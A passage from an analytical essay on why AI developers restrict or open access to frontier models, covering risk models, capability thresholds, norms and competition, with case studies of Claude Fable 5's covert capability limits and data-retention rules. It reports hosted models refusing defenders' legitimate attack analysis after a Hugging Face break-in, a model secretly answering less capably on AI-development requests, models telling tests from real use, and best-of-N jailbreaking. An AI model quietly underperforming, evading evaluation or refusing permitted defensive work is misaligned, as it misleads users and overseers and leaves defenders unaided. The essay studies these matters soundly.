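With a discount rate of 0.10 and θ at 0.80, the tipping point is 0.40 a year, so release is better if adversaries would need less than 2.5 years on average to find a substitute. At Commey's rate of 0.95 they would need about one year, so the developer should publish. If a new estimate modestly raises θ to 0.95, the tipping point rises to 1.9 a year, or an average wait of about six months, and the developer should keep control. There is no tipping point if θ is 1 or more, because release is then worse however fast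 adversaries are, or if θ is zero or less, because release is then at least as good even if they never find a substitute.

The defender-first policy helps only if selected defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ (mu) and the early period lasts τ (tau) years, the probability of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

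where λ is the adversaries' rate. Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5 a year means that defenders need about five months on average. A one-year head start then succeeds about 70% of the time, while a six-week one, the length Calder gave its 200 approved firms, succeeds about 24% of the time. With slow defenders (0.5) and fast adversaries (4), a full year succeeds only 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would barely help. The length of the early period is therefore weak evidence that a developer took defence seriously. The number of systems patched by the end of it would be much stronger.

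Commey then compares all four policies in a fuller version of the model, using 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then publication | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Each policy is best for some combinations of inputs. The percentages aren't probabilities, because Commey chose the input ranges to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. Because the choice of inputs may determine which policy comes out best, a developer that claims its policy follows from the calculation should publish the inputs and show that the same policy remains best under reasonable changes to them.

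Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. The shorter lag suggests that attackers can find substitutes sooner, though the time between two releases doesn't measure how long any particular attacker needs.

Also in July, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with hosted commercial models, but these refused requests that contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. A developer that had assumed its safeguards barely hindered defenders would have had reason to revise that estimate, though one incident can't show how often such refusals happen.

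### Thresholds as rules made in advance

Few companies could redo this calculation for every release, and outsiders would be unlikely to trust them if they did it in private. Many therefore do a rough version once, for a whole class of models, and publish the result as a capability threshold, like Calder's limit of 20 hacking tasks. Staff then only have to test whether a new model crosses it.

Before February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if they had passed it and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and assessed the model again. Calder's three decisions would fit this rule. Its January estimate corresponds to a model far below the threshold, its June estimate to one that has passed it without adequate safeguards, and its October estimate to one that has passed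 it with safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two levels, High and Critical. Under its 2025 version, a model that reaches High in a category such as biology or cybersecurity needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

Under a threshold rule, the gain from releasing a model does not affect the decision. If a model crosses the threshold and the safeguards are missing, the developer has promised to withhold it, however profitable release would be. Keeping that promise at a financial loss is evidence about the developer's motives, because a company acting on profit alone would probably break it.

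A threshold also leaves out much of what Commey's model includes. Commey notes that two equally capable models can call for different policies if one has more substitutes or would reach more defenders. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the most intensive checks for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well behind. That comparison allows for substitutes, but the rule for a given model would depend on what rivals had released, so the developer could no longer settle the outcome in advance.

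A developer can restrict a model over a risk that its published thresholds don't cover. Zhang cites Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos because of the model's hacking skills as an example of a model crossing a high threshold. But Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force since February 2026, contained no references to cyber operations. Earlier versions had listed them only as an ability under assessment. Anthropic may well have acted on a new estimate of harm when it withheld Mythos in April, but it did not apply a formal cyber threshold from that policy.

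### What the evidence should look like

If a revised estimate caused a reversal, the developer should have a dated estimate from before the decision that had shifted in a direction that supports it. A missing estimate would count strongly against this explanation, but finding one adds little support, because developers test their models routinely and a company responding to competition would also have evaluations on file. The estimate is stronger evidence if the file shows how it was made. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with how often an event has happened without AI and then estimates how much a model adds, with experts reviewing each scenario. Its team also deliberately falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert. A developer could test its own reviewers this way to find out whether they approve whatever figures they receive.

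If estimates of harm determine access, developers should also loosen it when test results show less danger and tighten it when they show more. Calder's decision fits this pattern poorly. Calder 3 completed only 12 hacking tasks, well under the limit of 20, and the board withheld its weights anyway. Concern about harm can explain this only if the board had learned something that made the old limit look too high, such as evidence that criminals were doing serious damage with a model that scored 12. Without a record from before 3 February that the board had learned something like this, the other explanations become more plausible.

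If a developer bases access on risk, two of its models with similar scores and safeguards should get similar access, even if one earns far more. This comparison works best for models the developer still hosts, since it can't withdraw published weights. It works badly between companies. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The two may disagree about the risk or count different shares of the damage.

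Better safeguards should lead developers to reopen access. In the example, Calder restricted its model at 15% and reopened it when better classifiers brought the figure down to 3%. If it had kept the restriction, we would look for another cause, such as customers paying more for exclusive access or staff who now objected to release on principle. Developers are far more willing to restrict a model when doing so costs them little, so the most convincing record would include a developer withholding a profitable model after a bad result and returning it to customers after a good one. This test suits hosted models better than open weights, because users can remove safeguards that come with the weights. In Commey's model, however, removable safeguards still have some value because they deter casual misusers.

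### The objection that any estimate will do

Too few frontier models have been released to measure how often a release causes $10 billion of damage. If experts' estimates run from 1% to 20%, Calder can choose one above or below its cut-off. It can also halve its estimate of the damage to $5 billion, which raises the cut-off to 20%. The explanation then fits any decision, which was also the problem with the broad account of benefits and drawbacks.

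AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that developers and lawmakers often restrict open models based on speculative projections, and that they should weigh confidence in an estimate alongside the probability and severity of harm. Low confidence can just as easily be used to excuse a careless release, though the article focuses less on that risk.

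The article's position is closer to the argument from option value than their seemingly opposite conclusions suggest. Uncertainty made waiting worthwhile for Calder because a test was due in three months and could have changed its decision. An open-ended delay with no test planned lacks that justification, and it is the kind of delay the article has most reason to attack.

Fixed thresholds are the best reply to the objection. Anyone with the test results can check whether the model completed more than 20 tasks, whereas nobody outside Calder can check whether the added probability was 9% or 11%. The rule still depends on a judgement about risk, but Calder made that judgement before it knew which model the rule would affect. How much this helps depends on whether the test is clear and the threshold stays the same.

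Test results are becoming harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, frontier models can also increasingly tell a test from real use, which makes a low score less reassuring.

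Developers also revise their thresholds and the commitments attached to them. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' own accounts of the revisions did not identify 64% of the material changes on a strict reading, or 30% on a lenient one. These figures cover every kind of commitment, including security and governance, so the 75% may not hold for access thresholds alone. An AI system did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. Still, an imbalance this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that published thresholds constrain developers.

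A developer may weaken a threshold because it has learned that an ability is less dangerous than it feared. There should then be dated evidence for the new threshold, as there should be for a decision about a single model. Marked-up copies of each revision make such changes easier to find. Anthropic described its April 2026 policy changes as two minor updates and some small edits, but Zhu found five material changes among them, all visible in the marked-up version that Anthropic published.

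The research threshold shows how much the timing matters. Anthropic reported its difficulty with Opus 4.6 on 10 February, and version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February. Williams and Freund report that the new version replaced the threshold with one that models would reach later. They also report that it dropped the commitment that, once a model crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would make a formal case that the risks were acceptable. Version 3.0 also dropped the implied promise to pause if safeguards fell short, a change Anthropic justified partly by pointing to its rivals.

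This sequence fits the objection, since Anthropic changed the threshold just as models approached it. It also fits Anthropic's account, in which crossing the old thresholds had such burdensome consequences that the company had an incentive not to declare them crossed. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on 10 February, which a company trying to hide the problem would have been unlikely to do. But the check has to use the text in force on the day of the decision, because an analyst who checked Opus 4.6 only against the new threshold would see a comfortable margin where Anthropic itself had reported a close call.

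## Changed norms inside companies and among researchers

Calder stopped publishing weights with Calder 3, even though that model was weak enough to publish under the company's own rule, so a new estimate of harm doesn't explain this well. The board may instead have come to think that a responsible company doesn't publish weights, whatever a model scores, which would be a changed norm. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. It is about states, but much of its account also applies to companies.

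### Two ways of deciding

*The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (March and Olsen, 1998) distinguishes two logics of action. People who follow the logic of consequences compare their options by the likely results. A Calder executive reasoning this way would ask what publishing the weights would lead to. People who follow the logic of appropriateness ask what kind of situation they are in, what their role is, and what someone in that role ought to do. An executive following this logic would ask what a responsible AI company does with a model like this.

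March and Olsen think that most actions involve both logics, and they describe four views of how the two relate. On one view, people follow whichever logic is clearer, so norms matter most when consequences are hard to estimate. Frontier developers are increasingly in this position because their test results are becoming harder to interpret. On another view, people use one logic to make the main decision and the other to settle the details. For example, Calder might withhold a model because of a risk estimate and then follow professional custom in deciding which outside researchers may test it.

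The third view is that a policy may continue for a different reason than it began. People start doing something because it benefits them, and with experience it becomes a rule that they teach newcomers. Calder may have begun hosting models to charge for them. After five years it employs monitoring teams, and new staff learn that publishing weights is reckless. The policy would then survive even if hosting stopped being profitable.

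On the fourth view, either logic can be seen as a special case of the other. Following a rule may just be a way of calculating with less effort, or calculating may be the rule that business people follow. If so, no evidence could separate norms from interests. March and Olsen distinguish the two logics because they imply different causes of change. If Calder decides by consequences, its policy should change when its estimates or incentives do. If it decides by what is appropriate, its policy should change when its staff change or come to see the company's role differently.

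### How a norm reaches an access decision

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. First, a few committed people ("norm entrepreneurs") persuade others to adopt it. If enough important actors adopt it, the norm then spreads quickly through imitation and social pressure. In the last stage, people take it for granted and stop discussing it. Many norms never get that far. For women's suffrage, the first stage lasted from 1848 to 1930. By then 20 countries had adopted it, and about 48 more did so in the next 20 years.

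In an AI company, the first stage would be pressure from staff. A few employees argue that a certain kind of release is wrong, and they need somewhere to argue it, such as a safety committee or an internal forum. If this fails, they may do something their employer considers improper, such as resigning in public, much as suffragettes broke windows.

Professional criticism and imitation belong to the second stage. Finnemore and Sikkink say leaders give in to peer pressure because they want to appear legitimate, to belong, and to be well thought of, including by themselves. Critics appeal to these motives by pointing out gaps between a leader's words and actions. In 2019, for example, many researchers criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2. An executive might also copy a developer that staff admire, without reassessing the risk.

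Hiring matters most in the third stage, because professional training teaches people values as well as skills. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the clean-up of the Mediterranean, in which ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. If Calder fills its release committee with people from computer security, it may become more restrictive without anyone on the committee changing their mind. Departures can have the same effect if the people who favoured publishing leave.

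Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely starts to spread quickly before about a third of states have adopted it. This threshold is less useful for AI developers, because a third of six frontier developers is two, and two could easily adopt the same norm by coincidence. Their other condition, that some members count for more than others, is more useful. Support for a ban on land mines meant more from France and Britain, which produced them, than from a country that had none. Likewise, a promise to withhold dangerous models means more from a developer that has one, because a developer without one gives up nothing by making it.

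### Openness and structured access

The older norm in AI research is that people should publish their work, including models where possible, so that others can use and check it. It competes with a newer norm that developers should offer capable models only under controlled conditions. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, called this structured access. In practice, it usually means that developers host the model and limit how people use it.

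The best argument for openness is that nobody should have to take a developer's word about its model. A developer has reasons to overlook the model's flaws, and sometimes to exaggerate its dangers, and outsiders can't properly check for either without the model. Openness also lets people build on each other's work. Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and every frontier developer has benefited, including those that now publish little. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert adds a political argument in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He doesn't believe one private company will keep control of a technology this powerful. In the long run, he expects governments to want it either under their own control or open, and he thinks open is much safer.

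The best argument for structured access is that most people need a model's answers, not its weights. A developer that keeps the weights private can give nearly everyone the benefit of the model, let outsiders test it, and still cut off the few who abuse it. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer cut anyone off, and the people who might be harmed had no say in the decision.

But the host controls the model they test and can change what it does for a particular kind of user, who may be unable to tell. Anthropic made such a change in June 2026.

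### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but it had added safeguards. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was notified. Anthropic disclosed in a 319-page document about the two models that it treated requests about one other subject differently. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage.

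The limits applied to requests about "frontier LLM development", the building of the most capable large language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems that run the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Fable would still answer these requests, but less capably and without telling the user. Anthropic would do this by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity while it ran, or fine-tuning a small part of it, according to a passage quoted in Interconnects. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

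Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the reasons. The company was concerned about speeding up AI development as a whole, and especially about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without matching safeguards. It was unsure how severe these risks were. It had described the concern in a February risk report, and its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The rule had not changed, but Anthropic had begun to enforce it inside the model.

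Critics responded within hours. Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to impose the visible limits on biology and hacking, even if they were too sensitive. But he could not trust a model that became less capable without notice, and he asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier for AI research, as it had for the other subjects. He thought the difference made the measure look like a way to entrench Anthropic's market position. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, called the limits "secret sabotage". He wrote that they greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopoly.

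Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Andrew Ng, who used to lead the Google Brain research team, thought the limits on hacking and bioweapons were well justified. But he thought Anthropic was using safety arguments to hinder competitors, and he compared the AI-research limits to Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools. He still objected after Anthropic made those limits visible.

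By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and announced a change. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses, so these have to be robust and take time to build. Anthropic said hidden safeguards could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives (harmless requests caught by mistake). It now considered hiding them the wrong trade-off.

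| | At launch | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted subject | Frontier LLM development | The same |
| In Anthropic's apps | Fable gives a weakened answer | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Through the API | Fable gives a weakened answer | Anthropic blocks the request; developers can opt in to an answer from Opus |
| Notice to the user | None | A notice or a stated reason each time |
| False positives | Very few, by Anthropic's account | Possibly more while Anthropic refines the classifiers |

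The change gave users information but no additional access to Fable's abilities. The visible version may even have restricted more people, if the false positives did increase. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction. The news site Silicon Canals reports that Anthropic later described the scope more narrowly, as data pipelines for the largest models and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. It also says Anthropic presented the measure as a way to keep foreign adversaries from speeding up their own training.

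### Norms or commercial interest?

The original limits are hard to attribute to a changed norm. Anthropic already prohibited the use in question, and no published record shows its staff deciding in the spring of 2026 that such work had become improper. The change was in the model's ability to speed up AI development. The stated reason for the limits is an estimate of harm, which Anthropic didn't invent for the launch, since the February risk report came out months earlier.

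Commercial interest is equally consistent with the limits. A rival would want help with the restricted work, and Goldman notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch. Anthropic also calls the limits "competitive use safeguards" in one section of the system card, but this is weak evidence because the name could come from the clause in the terms of service about competing models.

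Howard's objection is stronger evidence against a norm than against the harm estimate. If Anthropic had come to believe that nobody should accelerate frontier AI, that belief would apply to Anthropic too, but Anthropic said it was worried about developers with worse safeguards than its own. We could separate that worry from commercial interest by looking at how Anthropic treats AI researchers who pose little risk. It was setting up access to Mythos 5's biology abilities for vetted users. A similar programme for academic AI researchers would support the stated concern, especially if some of them worked on open models that compete with Claude.

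Anthropic hid the limits because it wanted to release Fable quickly, and visible safeguards would have taken longer. It had tried early prototypes and interviewed its models about the safeguards, so hiding them wasn't an oversight. Lambert argues that a company for which safety procedures were non-negotiable would have waited. That goes a little far, since delay also has downsides for users, but it does suggest that commercial pressure shaped the safeguards.

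A norm seems to explain the retreat better. Almost everyone in the dispute agreed that a tool should either do what its user asks or say that it won't, and Anthropic had broken that norm. Goldman reports that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The apology contains both of March and Olsen's logics. "The wrong tradeoff" is about consequences, while the statement that users "should have visibility" into the safeguards is about what a company owes them.

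A company thinking only of sales might also have retreated. The limits affected very little traffic, but any developer who had read about them could wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. We might put the probability of a retreat within two days at 0.8 if the norm was the main cause and 0.7 if lost business was, so the retreat is only weak evidence for the norm (less than one decibel). It would help to know whether Anthropic decided before or after large customers complained. A US government order soon led the company to suspend Fable altogether, so we can learn little from later usage figures about how many customers it would have lost over the dispute alone.

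Anthropic gave up the secrecy but kept the restriction. If the openness norm had governed the decision, Anthropic would have dropped both. The norm against misleading users was also much older than Fable, so it had not changed in June. Critics enforced an existing norm after a breach came to light. This differs from how Calder's board might have turned against publishing weights.

### The employee letter of July 2026

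An employee letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. It is evidence of its signatories' views, and so of the kind of staff pressure we would expect in Finnemore and Sikkink's first stage. It does not show how many of their colleagues disagreed or stayed silent, or whether opinion had recently changed.

The letter also does not show that staff opinion changed any decision about access. Its title refers to the pace of AI development, and a company can slow its research without changing who may use its existing models, or restrict a model while training the next one at full speed. The letter came too late to have caused Fable's limits or their revision. The break-in at Hugging Face in July gave developers a separate reason to tighten access, which could explain decisions made after that month. To credit the letter with a change, we would need a record of what the company had planned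 before it and evidence that managers changed the plan because of it. A note of a meeting with the signatories would be enough if the meeting came before any new test result or customer complaint.

### Evidence that a norm caused a reversal

Timing is the most useful evidence. If a norm changed first, traces of it should appear before the incentives changed. Emails might start to describe publishing weights as "irresponsible" rather than "risky" or "expensive", or a new head of research might arrive from a company that never publishes. If this language appears only after a rival has taken Calder's customers, it is more likely to be a justification. Few outsiders see such emails, but they can also date changes in job advertisements, conference talks and the names on release documents.

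Following a norm is also stronger evidence that a company accepts it when doing so puts the company at a disadvantage. Making Fable's limits visible hurt Anthropic somewhat, since users could now probe them. Dropping the restriction, which Anthropic did not do, might have hurt it more by giving rivals its best model's help. The episode is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic accepts a norm of candour toward its users, but it reveals little about whether the company would accept a norm that required a real commercial sacrifice.

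Finnemore and Sikkink say that we recognise a breach of a norm by the disapproval it provokes. Competitors would complain about Fable's limits whether or not they thought them improper, so criticism from people who usually agree with Anthropic is better evidence of a breach. Researchers may also go beyond criticism and refuse to work for the company or review its papers. If nobody objects, there may be no norm, or the norm may be so well established that nobody thinks of breaking it. To tell which, we can look at whether companies feel obliged to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which explained at length why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without a norm against them.

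Commercial self-interest is a weaker explanation when companies in different markets adopt the same policy. If Calder, which sells access, and Harrow, which earns its money from advertising, both stop publishing weights within a year, the wish to protect access fees could explain only Calder's decision. A shared norm could explain both, but so could a new law or an alarming incident. Similar decisions by companies in the same market are weaker evidence of a shared norm. OpenAI restricted a cyber model after criticising Anthropic for doing the same, but the two compete for many of the same customers, so commercial self-interest could also explain the change.

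### When the speaker is insincere

A sceptic will say that norms don't drive these decisions, and that companies do what is profitable and then describe it in the moral language of the day, calling a closed model "responsible" and an open one "democratic". Ball's warning shows how easily a safety argument can come to look like a cover for commercial interest, and nothing in Fable's system card could disprove the sceptic's view of Anthropic's motives.

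Even so, a public commitment can constrain a company that doesn't believe in it. Fable's hidden limits became public because Anthropic had described them in its system card, a document it publishes with every major release. Critics could then compare the limits with the company's claims to openness about safety. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how campaigners use gaps between claims and conduct to embarrass leaders into changing their behavior, which works even on cynical leaders if they care what others think. March and Olsen's third view suggests a slower effect, in which a company may start publishing system cards to impress legislators, but over the years will hire people whose job is to write them and who object when a manager wants something left out.

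A commitment constrains a developer only until the developer rewrites the policy, and most of the changes that Zhu traced made policies weaker. An insincere company can therefore keep its word until doing so becomes burdensome and then change the text. That is harder if outsiders keep dated copies and staff are willing to complain.

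## Competitive pressure

A commitment can become burdensome if it drives away a company's customers. But competitive pressure is hard to test as an explanation because it can push a developer to either loosen or tighten access.

### Why rivals can loosen or tighten access

A developer that is behind needs people to try its model, so it may cut prices or drop conditions. It may also publish weights so that outside programmers build tools for its model rather than a rival's. Publishing weights can also help a company whose main business is something else. Economists call products that people use together, such as printers and ink, complements. A company that sells one gains when the other gets cheaper. Harrow, the invented developer that makes its money from advertising, gains if free models bring more people to its sites. This is one possible explanation for Meta's changing policy on open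 weights.

A leader has more to protect, and may also find that it can charge more by selling to fewer people:

| Pressure | Who is most likely to feel it | Expected change | What should end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs users | Follower | Wider release, lower prices, fewer conditions | Enough paying customers |
| Needs outside programmers | Follower | Open weights | A large stock of tools for its models |
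| Wants a cheaper complement | Company with another main business | Open weights | AI becoming the main business |
| Wants to protect a lead | Leader | Hosted access only | A rival catching up |
| Fears distillation | Leader | Hidden reasoning, bans on training with its answers | Rivals having little left to copy |
| Is short of computing power | Any, often after a popular launch | Usage caps, vetted access | New chips |
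| Can sell scarcity | Leader | Vetted access at a high price | An equally good model on general sale |

The last column helps separate these motives from fear of misuse. A developer short of chips can be expected to limit recipes and tax advice as strictly as hacking questions and to lift the limits when new chips arrive, while a developer that fears hacking has no reason to do either.

Scarcity is harder to detect as a motive for restricting access. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it charged less than half the price of Mythos Preview, its earlier restricted model, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Mythos Preview was still the most expensive major model. A company might charge a high price for a restricted model to profit from scarcity, or because the model costs a lot to run. Investors may also welcome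 restraint, as the rise in Anthropic's share price after its November pause suggests.

### A game with two developers

Suppose Calder and Harrow each have a powerful model and must choose whether to restrict it or open it to everyone. The first number in each cell is Calder's payoff and the second is Harrow's:

| | Harrow restricts | Harrow opens |
|---|---|---|
| **Calder restricts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
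| **Calder opens** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both restrict, they avoid scandals and share the market. If only one opens, it takes most of the other's customers.

Restriction breaks down because the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by opening access whatever the other does. If Harrow restricts, Calder gets a payoff of 4 by opening and 3 by restricting. If Harrow opens, Calder gets 2 by opening and 1 by restricting. Harrow faces the same choice, so both open and get 2, although each would get 3 if both restricted. A mutual promise to restrict doesn't help, because each company would gain by breaking it.

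Now suppose that customers lose trust in a developer that opens a dangerous model while its rival restricts access, and that this lowers the lone opener's payoff from 4 to 2. Calder now does better by restricting if Harrow restricts, with 3 against 2, and still does better by opening if Harrow opens. Both restricting and both opening are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

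How confident does Calder have to be? If it thinks Harrow will restrict with probability p, restricting is worth 3p + (1 − p) on average, while opening is worth 2 either way. Restricting is better if p is above 50%. More generally, if the loss of trust costs the lone opener t, restriction pays when

p > 1 / t

With a loss-of-trust penalty of 4, 25% confidence that a competitor will also restrict access is enough to justify restricting, while a penalty of 1.25 requires more than 80% confidence. With a penalty of 1 or less, restricting is never strictly better. A small loss of trust therefore doesn't change a company's decision, and a moderate one leads to restriction only between companies that already expect restraint from each other.

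Repeating the game can deter a breach without the penalty. Suppose the companies play the original game with every new model, and each would respond to a breach by opening from then on. A company that opens alone then gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so it has no reason to open if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This deterrent depends on the rival noticing the breach. A rival will notice published weights but may not notice that a developer has weakened a classifier.

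Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made a broader version of this argument in their 2019 paper *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They worried that competition would lead companies to spend too little on safety, and they named five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to a quantity in the game:

| Condition | Change in the game |
|---|---|
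| High trust | A higher p |
| Shared upside | More than 3 for restricting together |
| Low exposure | More than 1 for restricting alone |
| Low advantage | Less than 4 for opening alone |
| Shared downside | Less than 2 for opening together |

Losing customer trust is one reason a company might gain little by loosening access alone. A law that fined the company for doing so would have the same effect on the payoffs, so a stable restriction doesn't show whether trust or the law is sustaining it. It also doesn't show that the public benefits, since each company's payoff of 3 may include the higher prices customers pay when neither company offers more access.

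*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a harsher contest in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a safe rival, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

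If the teams know each other's ability, the leader's safety level in equilibrium is its lead divided by the enmity between teams (e), up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would be tempted to cut its own safety to overtake, accepting the risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4.

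The model is about building AI, not giving access to it, but restricting access to an AI system also slows its developer down if the developer loses revenue and user feedback. On that reading, a developer with a long lead can keep restrictions that it would drop as its rivals got closer. If harm were the only consideration, access would depend on what the system can do, regardless of its developer's rank.

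Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's abilities. In the two-company game, by contrast, information helps, because a company restricts access only if it expects its rival to do the same. The effect depends on the kind of information. The danger falls if Harrow can check Calder's restrictions, but rises if Harrow learns that Calder is one month behind.

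### Anthropic's data-retention change

Many of Anthropic's business customers had zero data retention. On 9 June 2026, the company required them to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted to use its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations. According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, the company did not extend the rule to its latest Opus model.

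Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives examples of the misuse that retention is meant to catch. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of requests that individually look harmless. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on the security blog ai.rud.is, finds another of the company's reasons more convincing. Criminals had used stolen accounts or keys to attack the customers who owned them, and Anthropic had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

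Competition is a poor explanation for this tightening. No rival had introduced such a rule, so Anthropic was restricting alone, in the game's terms, and making its product less attractive to banks and law firms.

Customers responded quickly. Microsoft reportedly limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the terms, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*, though it also had its own alternatives to offer them. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. For regulated companies, the obstacle was often paperwork, because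 accepting Anthropic as another holder of their data meant notifying their own customers and reworking contracts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains.

In a risk report published on 14 August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Six days later, an unnamed source told Reuters that a softer policy had been in development for months, according to the copy of the story carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. If the source is right, Anthropic was already working on the softer policy when it published the report, which weakens the prediction as evidence that the company was willing to lose money for safety.

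On 19 August, OpenAI said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that eligible customers would keep zero retention, and it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system to look for misuse across several requests. It noted that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, an obvious reference to Anthropic. The next day Bloomberg reported Anthropic's plans, and Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm them. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* quotes him saying that the two companies had reached "the same conclusion - and the same solution".

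Anthropic announced its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and began rolling out an early form in November, four days after its shares started trading. Customers can now keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for the company's most advanced models, said in a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard that Anthropic's software occasionally scans the data for 15 minutes at a time.

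| | Anthropic from June | Anthropic's new system | OpenAI's August preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data is | With Anthropic or its cloud partners | The customer's own cloud account | With the customer, or encrypted with OpenAI |
| How long | 30 days | 30 days | OpenAI named no period |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer, if eligible and if it asks | The customer, if it chooses | The customer |
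| What the developer gets from a warning | Approved staff can read flagged content | An alert without the content | The type and severity of the activity |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, which can share content with OpenAI |

OpenAI was also testing a further step, private inference, which would hide requests from the company even while its computers were answering them.

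By November the terms were similar, but Anthropic had reached them by giving up custody of the data while keeping the monitoring, and OpenAI by proposing more monitoring for customers who already had zero retention. OpenAI wrote in its post that the new system would let it *continue* to offer zero retention, although some coverage presents the option as new in August. A wish to win customers explains Anthropic's move better than OpenAI's, since few customers ask for more monitoring of their requests.

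### Competition or a technical solution?

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the rival account, in which the company needed to watch for patterns over time, customers found its storage of their data difficult, and engineers found a way to satisfy both. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Such a system takes more than a day to design, so OpenAI's announcement of 19 August can at most have affected the timing of Anthropic's.

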